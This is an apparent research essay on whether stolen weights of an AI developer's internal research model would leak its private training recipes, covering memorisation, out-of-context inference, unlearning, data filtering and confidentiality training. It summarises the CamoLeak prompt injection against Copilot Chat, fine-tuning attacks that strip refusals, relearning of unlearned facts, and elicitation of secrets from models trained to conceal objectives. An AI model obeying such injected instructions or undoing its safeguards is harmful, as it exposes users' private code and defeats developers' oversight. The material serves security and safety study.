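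Later work gives a better idea of what such models learn. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models at IBM on two private repositories, one of them a database program with 13 million lines of C and C++. They tested the models only on files held out entirely from training, because training on other parts of the same files had inflated the scores.

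Fine-tuning a Granite model with 8 billion weights reduced the number of character edits needed to correct the best part of its output from 347 to 129 for logging calls in the database program, and from 84 to 42 for function calls in general. Giving the untuned model similar examples in the prompt reduced the number only to 170 for logging calls and 82 for function calls. So the fine-tuned model had learned the house style well enough to use it in files it had never seen.

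The model did not reliably get the values right. In one logging call, it put the arguments in the correct order, used the internal markers and named the right location, but gave the severity as an ordinary error when the real code used a more serious level. Finkler and colleagues say that models cannot reliably predict such "discretionary choices" unless the prompt specifies them. A default value is also a discretionary choice, though the thief hopes that 0.12 was in the training data, and this logging call was not. Still, a thief who asks a stolen model to write a new configuration file will get believable numbers in the right style, and the style is no evidence that the numbers are right.

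An experiment at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, suggests that a model can learn conventions without retaining much about particular files. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 8 million examples from the company's own Kotlin code. They fine-tuned a second version with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. The privacy budget allowed only 80,000 examples for this version.

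| Model | Overlap with the real code (ChrF++) | Detecting training examples (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal training | 69.3 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.3 | 0.901 |
| Fine-tuning with differential privacy | 74.8 | 0.606 |

AUC is the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen training example above a randomly chosen example that was not in training, so 0.5 is guessing. The private version got most of the improvement in completion, and its training examples were much harder to detect, although some of that may be because it was trained on a hundredth of the data. Conventions appear in thousands of files, so the model can learn them even when no single file has much influence. The method is designed to keep out a number that appears in only one file.

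Companies would more typically use the ordinary version. An attacker could determine fairly well whether a given snippet had been in its training data, but had to supply the snippet.

### Leakage through code assistants

The same problem can arise inside a company, when an assistant trained on the whole codebase shows an employee another team's restricted code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "autocomplete and code assistant leakage". It requires no break-in, and the employee may not realise that the code is sensitive. An attacker who has taken over an ordinary employee's account could use the assistant to extract restricted code deliberately.

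Stealing the weights would give an outsider much the same access as that account, but only if the assistant was trained on the restricted code. If the assistant instead searches the codebase while it works, the code is in the search index, not the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two examples, but neither shows a model recalling its training data. In the first, called CamoLeak, researchers hid instructions that made GitHub Copilot Chat send out code and keys from victims' private repositories. The assistant was reading those repositories at the time, so the attack would get nothing from a stolen weight file. In the second, researchers planted files in the training data of code-completion models to make them suggest insecure code, such as weak encryption. This shows that a few files can change what a model writes, but the attack inserted information rather than extracting it.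 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that security staff at frontier AI companies see leakage through internal AI tools as a growing concern. The memorisation experiments provide better evidence for recall from weights.

### The use of recovered code

A model's knowledge of its developer's code stops when training stops, so a thief might recover calls to a library that the developer replaced months ago. The method that code implements may stay useful for longer, even if a function such as `build_mix` no longer exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight's shelf life as depending on how soon better methods replace it and how soon someone else discovers it independently.

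The model could also reproduce a real value that the developer had since rejected. If the team first set `old_web_share` to 0.05 and later changed it to 0.12, both values may be in the training data, and the older one may appear more often. If the developer trained on code changes, as Google did with Gemini for Google, the model might instead reproduce the change from 0.05 to 0.12, and the thief would learn more from that than from the final value alone.

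Recovered code may also fail to run, because most functions depend on other files and internal services. Meeus and colleagues found that a simple automatic method could test only 12.8% of functions. A coding agent that built stand-ins for missing dependencies reached a clear result for about 90%, typically in two to five minutes per function. But the agent could see the whole original source file, and stand-ins that are good enough for a test would not train a model. Still, missing dependencies look like a smaller obstacle than they did a few years ago, and they hardly matter for a configuration file, which the thief only needs to read.

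The more serious objection is that a default value comes without the reasons for choosing it. The file gives 0.12 but not the damage to ordinary prose at 5% or the lost gain in maths at 25%. A thief with a very similar model and similar data could copy the number, but one with a different data mix would need to know what the number depends on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary AI company where a researcher on the data team needs to know how the efficiency of another team's training recipe depends on what is in the training data. The material she receives includes the settings and, separately, the internal analysis that produced them. Comments and descriptions of code changes sometimes include the reasons for a setting, but often they contain only "update defaults".

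A default may not be the value the developer uses. People often leave an old default in place and override it in the command that starts each run. The default could also be deliberately false. For the most sensitive insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting slightly altered settings or training recipes so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. A model trained on a planted file would learn the false value like any other.

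The values researchers chose for real runs would be better evidence than the default, particularly alongside the results. But those values may be spread over hundreds of launch commands and logs, with no file recording which worked best.

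## Could the model state a recipe that no document spells out?

A patient researcher could read those launch commands and logs and work out which settings did best. A model trained on them might be able to do the same. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out-of-context" because the evidence is in the training data, not the prompt, and "inductive" because the model must combine many pieces of evidence.

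Researchers generate documents that together imply a hidden fact, z, and train a model on them. None of the documents states z. The researchers then ask the model questions that look nothing like the documents and that it can answer only if it has inferred z. For an internal research model, z might be a rule about learning rates, and each document might be the record of one training run.

If models are good at inferring recipes that no document spells out, a developer could not keep a recipe out of the weights just by leaving the documents that state it out of the training data. Treutlein and colleagues had a similar worry that models might infer dangerous knowledge, such as how to make pathogens, even if developers tried to delete it from the training data.

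### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues gave code names to five large cities. Paris, for example, became City 50337. They calculated the distance from each one to 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away because a nearby city would have made the task too easy. They added a random error of up to 200 km, converted about half of the distances to miles, and rounded the results to the nearest hundred, so the model couldn't simply match the figures to distances it had memorised. They put each distance in its own document. One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 km. Other documents gave compass directions.

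A single distance places the city only on a large circle around Santiago. Several such circles cross near one point, which anyone with a map could see is close to Paris. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had no map and never received the documents side by side. It trained on 25,225 of them, once each, learning only to fill in the distance or direction.

Afterwards, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time. Guessing among the five cities would score 20%. On five-option multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

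An opening message in training and testing did give the model one hint. It said the model worked for a company that gives cities code numbers, so the model did not have to infer that City 50337 was a real place.

The other four tasks used different kinds of hidden fact:

| Task | What each document contains | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Usually knew which side was more likely, but was poor at giving the exact bias |
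| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function | Wrote correct code for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% average probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

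GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks it was tested on. It was not tested on Functions because of the cost. On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so it seems to have been better at drawing inferences from the training data. But the two models may differ in more than size, and OpenAI did not disclose how its fine-tuning service trained them.

Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. This essentially failed for cities, coins and parity, and adding more documents hardly helped. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling and combining documents when asked. However, they did not let the models reason in writing about the documents in the prompt, and in early trials GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at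 working from documents in its prompt.

The models sometimes learned roughly what was hidden but got the exact number wrong. When the hidden function was x + 5, GPT-3.5 often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had learned only that the function added a small number. Yet it recovered x + 883 in another experiment. When a coin had an 80% chance of heads, every model put the chance above 90%. A model that learned about data mixing in this way might correctly state that keeping some old web text helps and still get the 12% wrong.

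Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of prompts. They built special datasets for each task. Ordinary training data contain many irrelevant documents, but their greater variety could also help. They thought models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### An example with 200 experiment records

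Suppose a developer trains a model on 200 experiment records like this one: "width 1,024, learning rate 0.004, final loss 2.87". Loss is the network's prediction error, so lower is better. The records cover five widths from 256 to 4,096, with 40 learning rates at each. No record says which rate was best, but the losses follow

loss = L_w + 0.02 · (log₂(η / η*))², with η* = 2.048 / w

Here w is the width, L_w is the lowest loss possible at that width, η is the learning rate and η* is the best one. The best rate halves each time the width doubles, from 0.008 at width 256 to 0.0005 at 4,096. Using twice or half the best rate adds 0.02 to the loss.

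To state the rule, the model would have to find the learning rate with the lowest loss at each width, then notice that this rate halves whenever the width doubles. Training doesn't require either step, because it only teaches the model to predict the next token, including the loss at the end of each record. But a model that could accurately predict the loss at every width and learning rate would contain the rule implicitly, because its predictions would determine the best rate at each width.

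This resembles the Functions task, but it is harder. GPT-3.5 had trouble describing functions that multiply a number and then add to it, and the relationship here has two inputs and is curved. There is also much less data here. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 relevant documents for each city or function, though they did not look for the minimum needed. In the coin task, a statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence. The models saw 1,500 flips of each coin, four times over, and all of them still preferred the answer 80%, even those trained on 70% coins.

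A tester could ask the model what learning rate to use at a width of 8,192, which is in none of the records.

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | The rate falls in proportion to width, as in the records |
| 0.00035 | The model thinks the rate falls with the square root of width |
| 0.0005 | The model copied the best rate for the nearest width it had seen |

The right answer alone would not show that the model worked out the rule from the records, because researchers have already published a similar rule for some kinds of network and the model might know it from their papers. The tester should also ask the same question of the model from before it trained on the records, and of a copy trained on records with the losses shuffled between runs. A stricter test would use made-up records in which the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the width to the power 0.7. The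 right answer would then be about 0.00031, which a model is unlikely to have got from a paper.

Noise makes the rule harder to find. Suppose the loss varies between runs with identical settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the developer compares one run at the best rate with one at twice that rate, the worse rate will give the lower loss about a quarter of the time. A statistician could average out most of this noise with 200 records spread over a wide range of rates. But researchers mostly try rates close to the one they expect to work, and those runs contain much less information about where the best rate is.

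Interacting settings are more of a problem, because more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the best rate also rises with the square root of the batch size B, the amount of text the network processes before each update:

η* = c · √B / w

If the developer always doubled the batch size when it doubled the width, the best learning rate in the records would fall only with the square root of width. The model might infer that rule correctly, but a thief who doubled the width and kept the same batch size would get a learning rate 41% too high by following it. A simple rule would also fail in the real case of the Olmo models, where the larger one had both the higher learning rate and the larger batches.

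### Familiar concepts and new ones

Later work on the mechanism suggests that this kind of inference is easiest when the model has already learned the answer. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several of the tasks with Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion weights. They trained an adapter on a single layer and found that it added nearly the same vector to the model's activations, apart from differences in size and sign, whether the input was a training example or an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

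They then trained a single vector without an adapter. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only where the code name appeared, and it worked about as well as the adapter. Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of a city such as Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about food, language and location, so training only has to push the code name towards that representation. This explanation must be incomplete, because the learned vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name.

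If the explanation is broadly right, the learning-rate rule should be fairly easy to infer, because a model trained on text about machine learning already has the concept of one quantity falling in proportion to another. A method that nobody outside the developer has thought of would be harder. The model would have to form the concept from the records, and neither the city task nor the function tasks required that.

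A model's prior knowledge can also lead it to a wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when Treutlein and colleagues gave it distances to nearby places in Turkey. They avoided the problem by using only very well-known cities. A research model might similarly give the published learning-rate rule when its developer's records supported a different one, and a thief would gain nothing from that answer because the published rule is already public.

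In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a model's related ability to recognise from examples something it has only read about. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, with no examples of the behaviours described. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier answers were in German, and asked its name. It said Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no conversation.

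GPT-4o did not manage this for the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three. But when Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels, the version that had read descriptions of Axolotl reached 50% after four rounds, compared with seven for a version that had not.

A thief might use this ability to diagnose failing training runs. If the developer's documents describe an internal training method and the problems it causes, the thief could show the stolen model a log from a failing run and ask which of those problems it resembles. That would be useful even if the model could not recite the documents. However, one success in three with simple chatbots is not much evidence that this would work, and the thief would need the right kind of log.

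### Stating a rule and acting on it

A model that has absorbed the learning-rate rule might suggest 0.00025 for a network of width 8,192 and be unable to explain why. Human experts often can't explain their tacit knowledge either. The thief would still benefit, because the model would choose good settings for the thief's own experiments.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured the gap between how models act and what they can state. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision, such as choosing a flat, using randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height and natural light. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates closely matched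 the characters' true weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 for the two models.

When Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to report their weights, the reports had a correlation of only 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini with the weights the models were using. The models had learned the rule better than they could describe it. Fine-tuning them on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The same fine-tuning also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.7.

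A thief could use Shenoy and colleagues' method by training an adapter on made-up rules for choosing settings, then asking the model about the developer's real ones. Nobody has shown that this works for research decisions, but the method's improvement on preferences the models already had gives some reason to think it could.

More simply, the thief can ask the model to choose a learning rate for ten different widths and plot the answers. If they fall on a line, the thief has the rule without the model having stated it. Plunkett and colleagues used much the same approach to find out what the models had learned. It works well for one or two settings, but the number of questions needed grows quickly when many settings interact.

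Evidence on how well models describe themselves is mixed. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, though the training examples contained no such description. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training a very small adapter on one layer. The vector that produced it was almost entirely different from the one for a model trained to write insecure code, so a model that can describe one habit may be unable to describe another. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), GPT-4.1 rated itself as more harmful after training that made it so, and as less harmful after further training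 reversed the change.

All of these experiments trained a narrow habit into a model and then asked about that habit. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, instead asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning, how they would behave on nine existing tests. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Frontier models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

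These tests concerned traits such as honesty and bias, not research methods. Even so, a thief who asks a stolen model how it chooses learning rates would probably get an account of how people in general choose them. The settings the model picks would be better evidence of how it chooses.

### From toy facts to a frontier recipe

A recipe has many more parts than a city or a coin. With 20 settings, there are 190 pairs that could interact. A formula with one effect for each setting and one interaction for each pair has 210 unknown numbers, more than the 200 records in the example could determine. The formula would need still more numbers to describe where the best value of each setting lies. Most interactions are probably small, and a model trained on thousands of papers can guess which ones matter. But then much of the inference relies on public knowledge, which the thief could get from any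 good model.

The best test with real experiments is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 records of AI experiments, which had used about 172,000 processor-hours, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much different changes would improve a system. They scored how well the predicted ranking matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five sets of experiments, the score averaged 0.51 when the model had only its general knowledge and 0.77 when it also had earlier records from the same set.

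For one small Olmo model, 320 records raised the score from 0.62 to 0.90. When the test was repeated with 13 language models, the lowest score with the records was higher than the highest score without them. Records from other projects also helped, but less, raising the average score from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison.

So a few hundred real records contain patterns that a current model can use, despite their noise and interacting settings. But Wang, Liu and colleagues put the records in the prompt, where the model could compare them and reason at length, rather than training the model on them. They hope to train models on such records but have not yet tested this.

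One of their cases shows how interactions between techniques can lead to wrong predictions. The optimizer Muon had improved results in most of the other projects, so a simple statistical method that averaged similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 on their measure. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036, because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude, without any records of past experiments, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035, so here general knowledge gave a better prediction than the pattern in the data.

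Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained research outcomes into a model's weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas from published papers, labelled only with which idea had worked better. On pairs that included at least one newer idea, and with a search tool to find earlier papers, the model picked the better idea 77% of the time, compared with 51% before fine-tuning. On a small set of unpublished ideas, its accuracy was 64%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, so the gain seems to depend on the model's existing knowledge of AI research.

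This is the best evidence that training on results can improve a model's research judgement without any document explaining the lesson. The model did much worse, scoring about 48%, when Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. Models may act on such knowledge better than they state it, but the low score could also be due to the training data. The reasoning in that data came from the original GPT-4.1, which was barely better than guessing, and Wen and colleagues suspect that much of it was unsound.

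*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains smaller models, with 8 billion weights, to make similar comparisons. *OmniPred* (2024) uses records even more like the 200 in the example, with the settings of a past experiment as the input and the measured result as the output. A developer with years of such records might well train a model on them to save computing power, and would then be putting the pattern in the weights deliberately.

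Newer models may also be better at combining facts after training. Treutlein and colleagues allowed no written reasoning. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall relevant facts from its weights and reason about them before answering. For instance, if it had learned separately that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it would have to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On questions like this, it did about as well as when all the facts were in the prompt. The skill carried over to a set of facts it had not practised on.

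A thief could train a stolen model in the same way to write down the runs it remembers and compare them. The model would have to recall individual records, which is difficult for facts it has seen only once or twice. Chaudhry and colleagues also found that their model remained poor at reversing a fact, such as naming a person from a description when it had learned the description from the name. This could be a problem for the thief, who wants to know which learning rate gave the lowest loss, because the experiment records give the rate first and the loss last. If the model had learned how loss generally varies with learning rate, it could instead predict the loss at several rates and choose the rate with the lowest loss.

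Models have gradually become better at predicting the results of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given earlier results from the same project. The average error, scaled so that tasks can be compared, has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo.

These results make it plausible that an internal research model would pick up simple regularities from its developer's records, particularly ones close to concepts it has already learned. It might also choose better experiments than a general model. No one has shown a model stating a whole recipe that it had to infer, and the errors with small constants and lesser-known cities suggest that the numbers in such a recipe would often be wrong.

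### An experiment that would settle it

The records that Wang, Liu and colleagues collected would be a good starting point. A research team could take several hundred of them, remove any text that draws conclusions, mix them with a much larger amount of ordinary company documents and code, and train a model on the result. It would keep back some experiments altogether, including all those at the largest width. It would then compare four versions:

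- the model before this training
- the model trained on the real records
- a copy trained on the same records with the results shuffled between experiments
- the original model with the real records in its prompt

Each version would predict the results of the experiments kept back, choose settings for new ones, and state the rules it was using. The team would then run the new experiments, which need not take much compute. Experiments on the small Olmo model in the collection averaged about 18 processor-hours each.

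If the model trained on the real records chose clearly better settings than the original and the shuffled copy, that would show it had inferred something useful from the records, which a thief would get with the weights. Comparing it with the fourth version would show how much it had failed to absorb. If it also stated correct rules that contradicted the published advice, developers would have to treat bare experiment logs as carefully as the reports that explain them. If it did no better than the shuffled copy, a thief would have to steal the records too to get the knowledge in them.

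The team should repeat the test with more settings varying at once. A model that passes when only width and learning rate vary might fail with 20 settings, which is much closer to a frontier recipe.

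## Would training the model to keep secrets still work after theft?

A developer could train its research model to decline questions about internal methods. If asked how much old web text to keep in a maths-heavy mix, the model would reply that it can't discuss internal settings. The developer could train a second model to give the same reply even though it had never seen the note about the 12%. An employee could not tell the two models apart by typing in questions, but only the first contains the number that a thief could try to extract.

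Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put this distinction in mathematical form. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights, and U whatever the developer does to the weights to protect the answer. U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. So if the note had said 15% instead of 12%, the protected weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Training a model to decline doesn't aim at this. It leaves the number in place and adds a tendency not to state it, which is also stored in the weights. A thief can alter the stolen copy, and the developer cannot put the tendency back.

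A research model also has to answer the developer's own researchers. If they get 12% when they ask, a thief who runs the file the same way will get 12% too. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the answer depend on something the thief lacks, such as a password in the prompt. Researchers have built password-locked models, but Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that a few true examples of the hidden ability are enough to unlock them.

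### How long refusals last

Most tests of learned refusals concern harmful requests rather than trade secrets, but developers would probably train models to refuse both in much the same way. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly each model complied with harmful requests. Tampering could raise every model's score above 0.74 while reducing its score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth.

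Five of the 21 models had extra defences. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model would make a poor research assistant because it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though early trials with models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

Developers of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), reports that the best result in tests by other teams is only several hundred steps. It adds that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

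A thief who fine-tunes the model might accidentally make it worse at keeping secrets. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, found that fine-tuning six models on harmless material, such as emotional conversations or debugging code, made them worse at judging what information to share. Standard tests of safety and ability did not reveal the problem. But the information was in the models' prompts or stored memories, so the result may not apply to facts learned in training.

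### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, which is a more ambitious goal than refusal. To check whether it had worked, Deeb and Roger gave an attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have lost and tested whether other facts came back. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so any recovered fact must still have been in the weights. They measured

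recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same attack

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three. For invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning, it was below 35% with two of the methods but still high with the third. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse.

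A developer would therefore have a better chance of removing notes it had added in a brief final round of training than notes mixed into a trillion tokens. But in the first case it probably still has the checkpoint from before that round and could use that instead. The test also gave the attacker 628 true facts. A thief who stole only the weights might have no true settings to start from, but one who also took a few configuration files would have some.

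Later work mostly supports this. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested withstood fine-tuning, and that a model regained nearly all of its performance on a hazardous biology test after 200 steps. A possible explanation, which *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) takes from earlier studies, is that unlearning disables a pathway the model uses to retrieve many facts, rather than erasing the facts one by one. Restoring the pathway for some facts would then restore it for the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes some progress with a method that reduces how much knowledge returns on Deeb and Roger's test, even when the compared models start from the same accuracy.

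Russinovich's defence assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing a model's refusals. He trained models to behave normally until that happens and then to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. Seven of the eight models he tried met his criteria. In those seven, another model judged that between 51% and 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw.

A similar defence might protect a recipe fairly well, since a thief who got the answer "15%" from the model would have no warning that it was wrong. But the errors were not consistent enough to stop a persistent attacker completely. Russinovich combined 64 answers to each request and reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests with one model, and for considerably more with some others. The defence also fails if the attacker has an unprotected version of the model, which the developer may well keep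 on the same servers. Nor does it solve the problem of authorised users, because a model that gives the developer's researchers correct answers has no refusal for the thief to remove.

### Leaving the notes out of training

It is much harder to give a model knowledge it never learned than to restore knowledge that was suppressed after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, with no measurable loss of unrelated ability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the protections added after training, but it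 did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that finding good text on the missing subject may be a greater obstacle than the computing. For a private recipe, that obstacle should be nearly insurmountable. Anyone who wants to teach a filtered model biology can get biology papers, but the developer's experiment log is private, and a thief who had it would not need the model to learn the recipe.

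Filtering also seems to work better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that for models with 1.8 billion weights, removing individual tokens on a subject from the training data made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching that subject.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by adding active suppression. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then occasionally trained the model in reverse on some of them to make it worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

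| Weights in the model | Filtering only | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio rises steeply with model size, but the amounts of text are tiny. The largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is around 0.01% of its pretraining. A model can apparently pick up medical language from very little text, but it could not learn the 12% this way because no text the thief could find contains it.

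Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some niche topics. A developer has the advantage of knowing which folders hold its research notes, but the filter could miss settings repeated in chats or launch commands, and the model might infer others.

The larger difficulty is that the developer trained the model on its own research notes so that the model would know them. Without the notes, the model would be close to an ordinary coding model for both the thief and the developer's researchers.

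Supplying the notes in the prompt avoids part of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered 1,000 questions about biology papers well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This is a weakness if anyone can download the model, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could benefit from it by connecting a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. An AI developer could do the same with its experiment records. Claude's predictions of experimental results improved greatly when Wang, Liu and colleagues put a few hundred past records in its prompt, so a research model may not need to be trained on such records to benefit from them. It would still miss any lesson that depends on more records than the search system finds or the prompt can hold.

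### Models trained to hide a secret

Some researchers have given models secrets to practise finding them. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described an "auditing game" in which investigators tried to discover an objective that a model had been trained to pursue and conceal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) adapted the game to factual secrets. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

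| Secret | How the model uses it | Success of the best techniques |
|---|---|---|
| One word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word | Low |
| Whether the user is a man or a woman | Gives advice that fits | Over 90% |
| A coded instruction in the prompt | Follows the instruction | Over 90% |

A small language model acted as the investigator. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess at the word or the user's gender, and five at the instruction. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The best techniques required only control over the text that the secret-keeping model continued. Methods that examined that model's internal activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues had mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data for the word and gender models, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in activations that would have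 made the secrets too easy to read.

The single word was hard to extract because training had strongly suppressed it in English. The researchers succeeded notably more often when they asked for it in another language. A developer could not protect a recipe by suppressing words, because a figure like 12% can also appear as 0.12, "about an eighth" or a line of code, and the model needs all of these for ordinary work.

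A recipe is harder to extract in other ways. One correct guess reveals the whole of a one-word secret, but a recipe has many parts. If a thief had a 90% chance of getting each of 30 settings right, and the chances were independent, the chance of getting all 30 would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Most of the settings would still be right, which might be enough for a capable team, though the team would not know which ones were wrong.

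This kind of secrecy can also fail because someone who reads enough of the model's hints can often work out the word "gold", even when the model refuses to say it. Similarly, a research model that won't state its developer's data mix may still write 12% into a configuration file when asked to plan an experiment. Training it not to do that would make it less useful to the people it was built for.

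In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Given ten guesses, an AI investigator identified 35.5% of the behaviours with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. But the extra tools gave almost no benefit on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training against confession.

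An internal research model trained on notes and reports more closely resembles the models that learned from documents, so its secrets may be among the easier ones to expose. But the investigator only had to name a general tendency, such as flattery, while the thief wants exact numbers.

All these secrets were artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. Several techniques drew out more true facts, and the strongest also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek's R1, but none stopped the false answers completely. The events also appear in many public documents, so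 the models had probably learned them much more thoroughly than they would learn a note from a single file.

### Protection against people who can only ask

Confidentiality training is more useful while the developer still runs the model. The developer can fix the format of each conversation, limit the number of questions and record who asked them. An employee from another team would then be in roughly the same position as the investigator with ordinary chat access, but would have less freedom to experiment and might be caught. The training could also reduce accidental leaks through coding assistants.

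The developer can also repair the protection in its own copy of the model, but not in a stolen one. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that applying the unlearning update again after fine-tuning restored some of its effect, so a developer could do this with little compute each time it updated the model. If an employee reported that a certain question got the model to reveal a secret, the developer could train against that question the same day.

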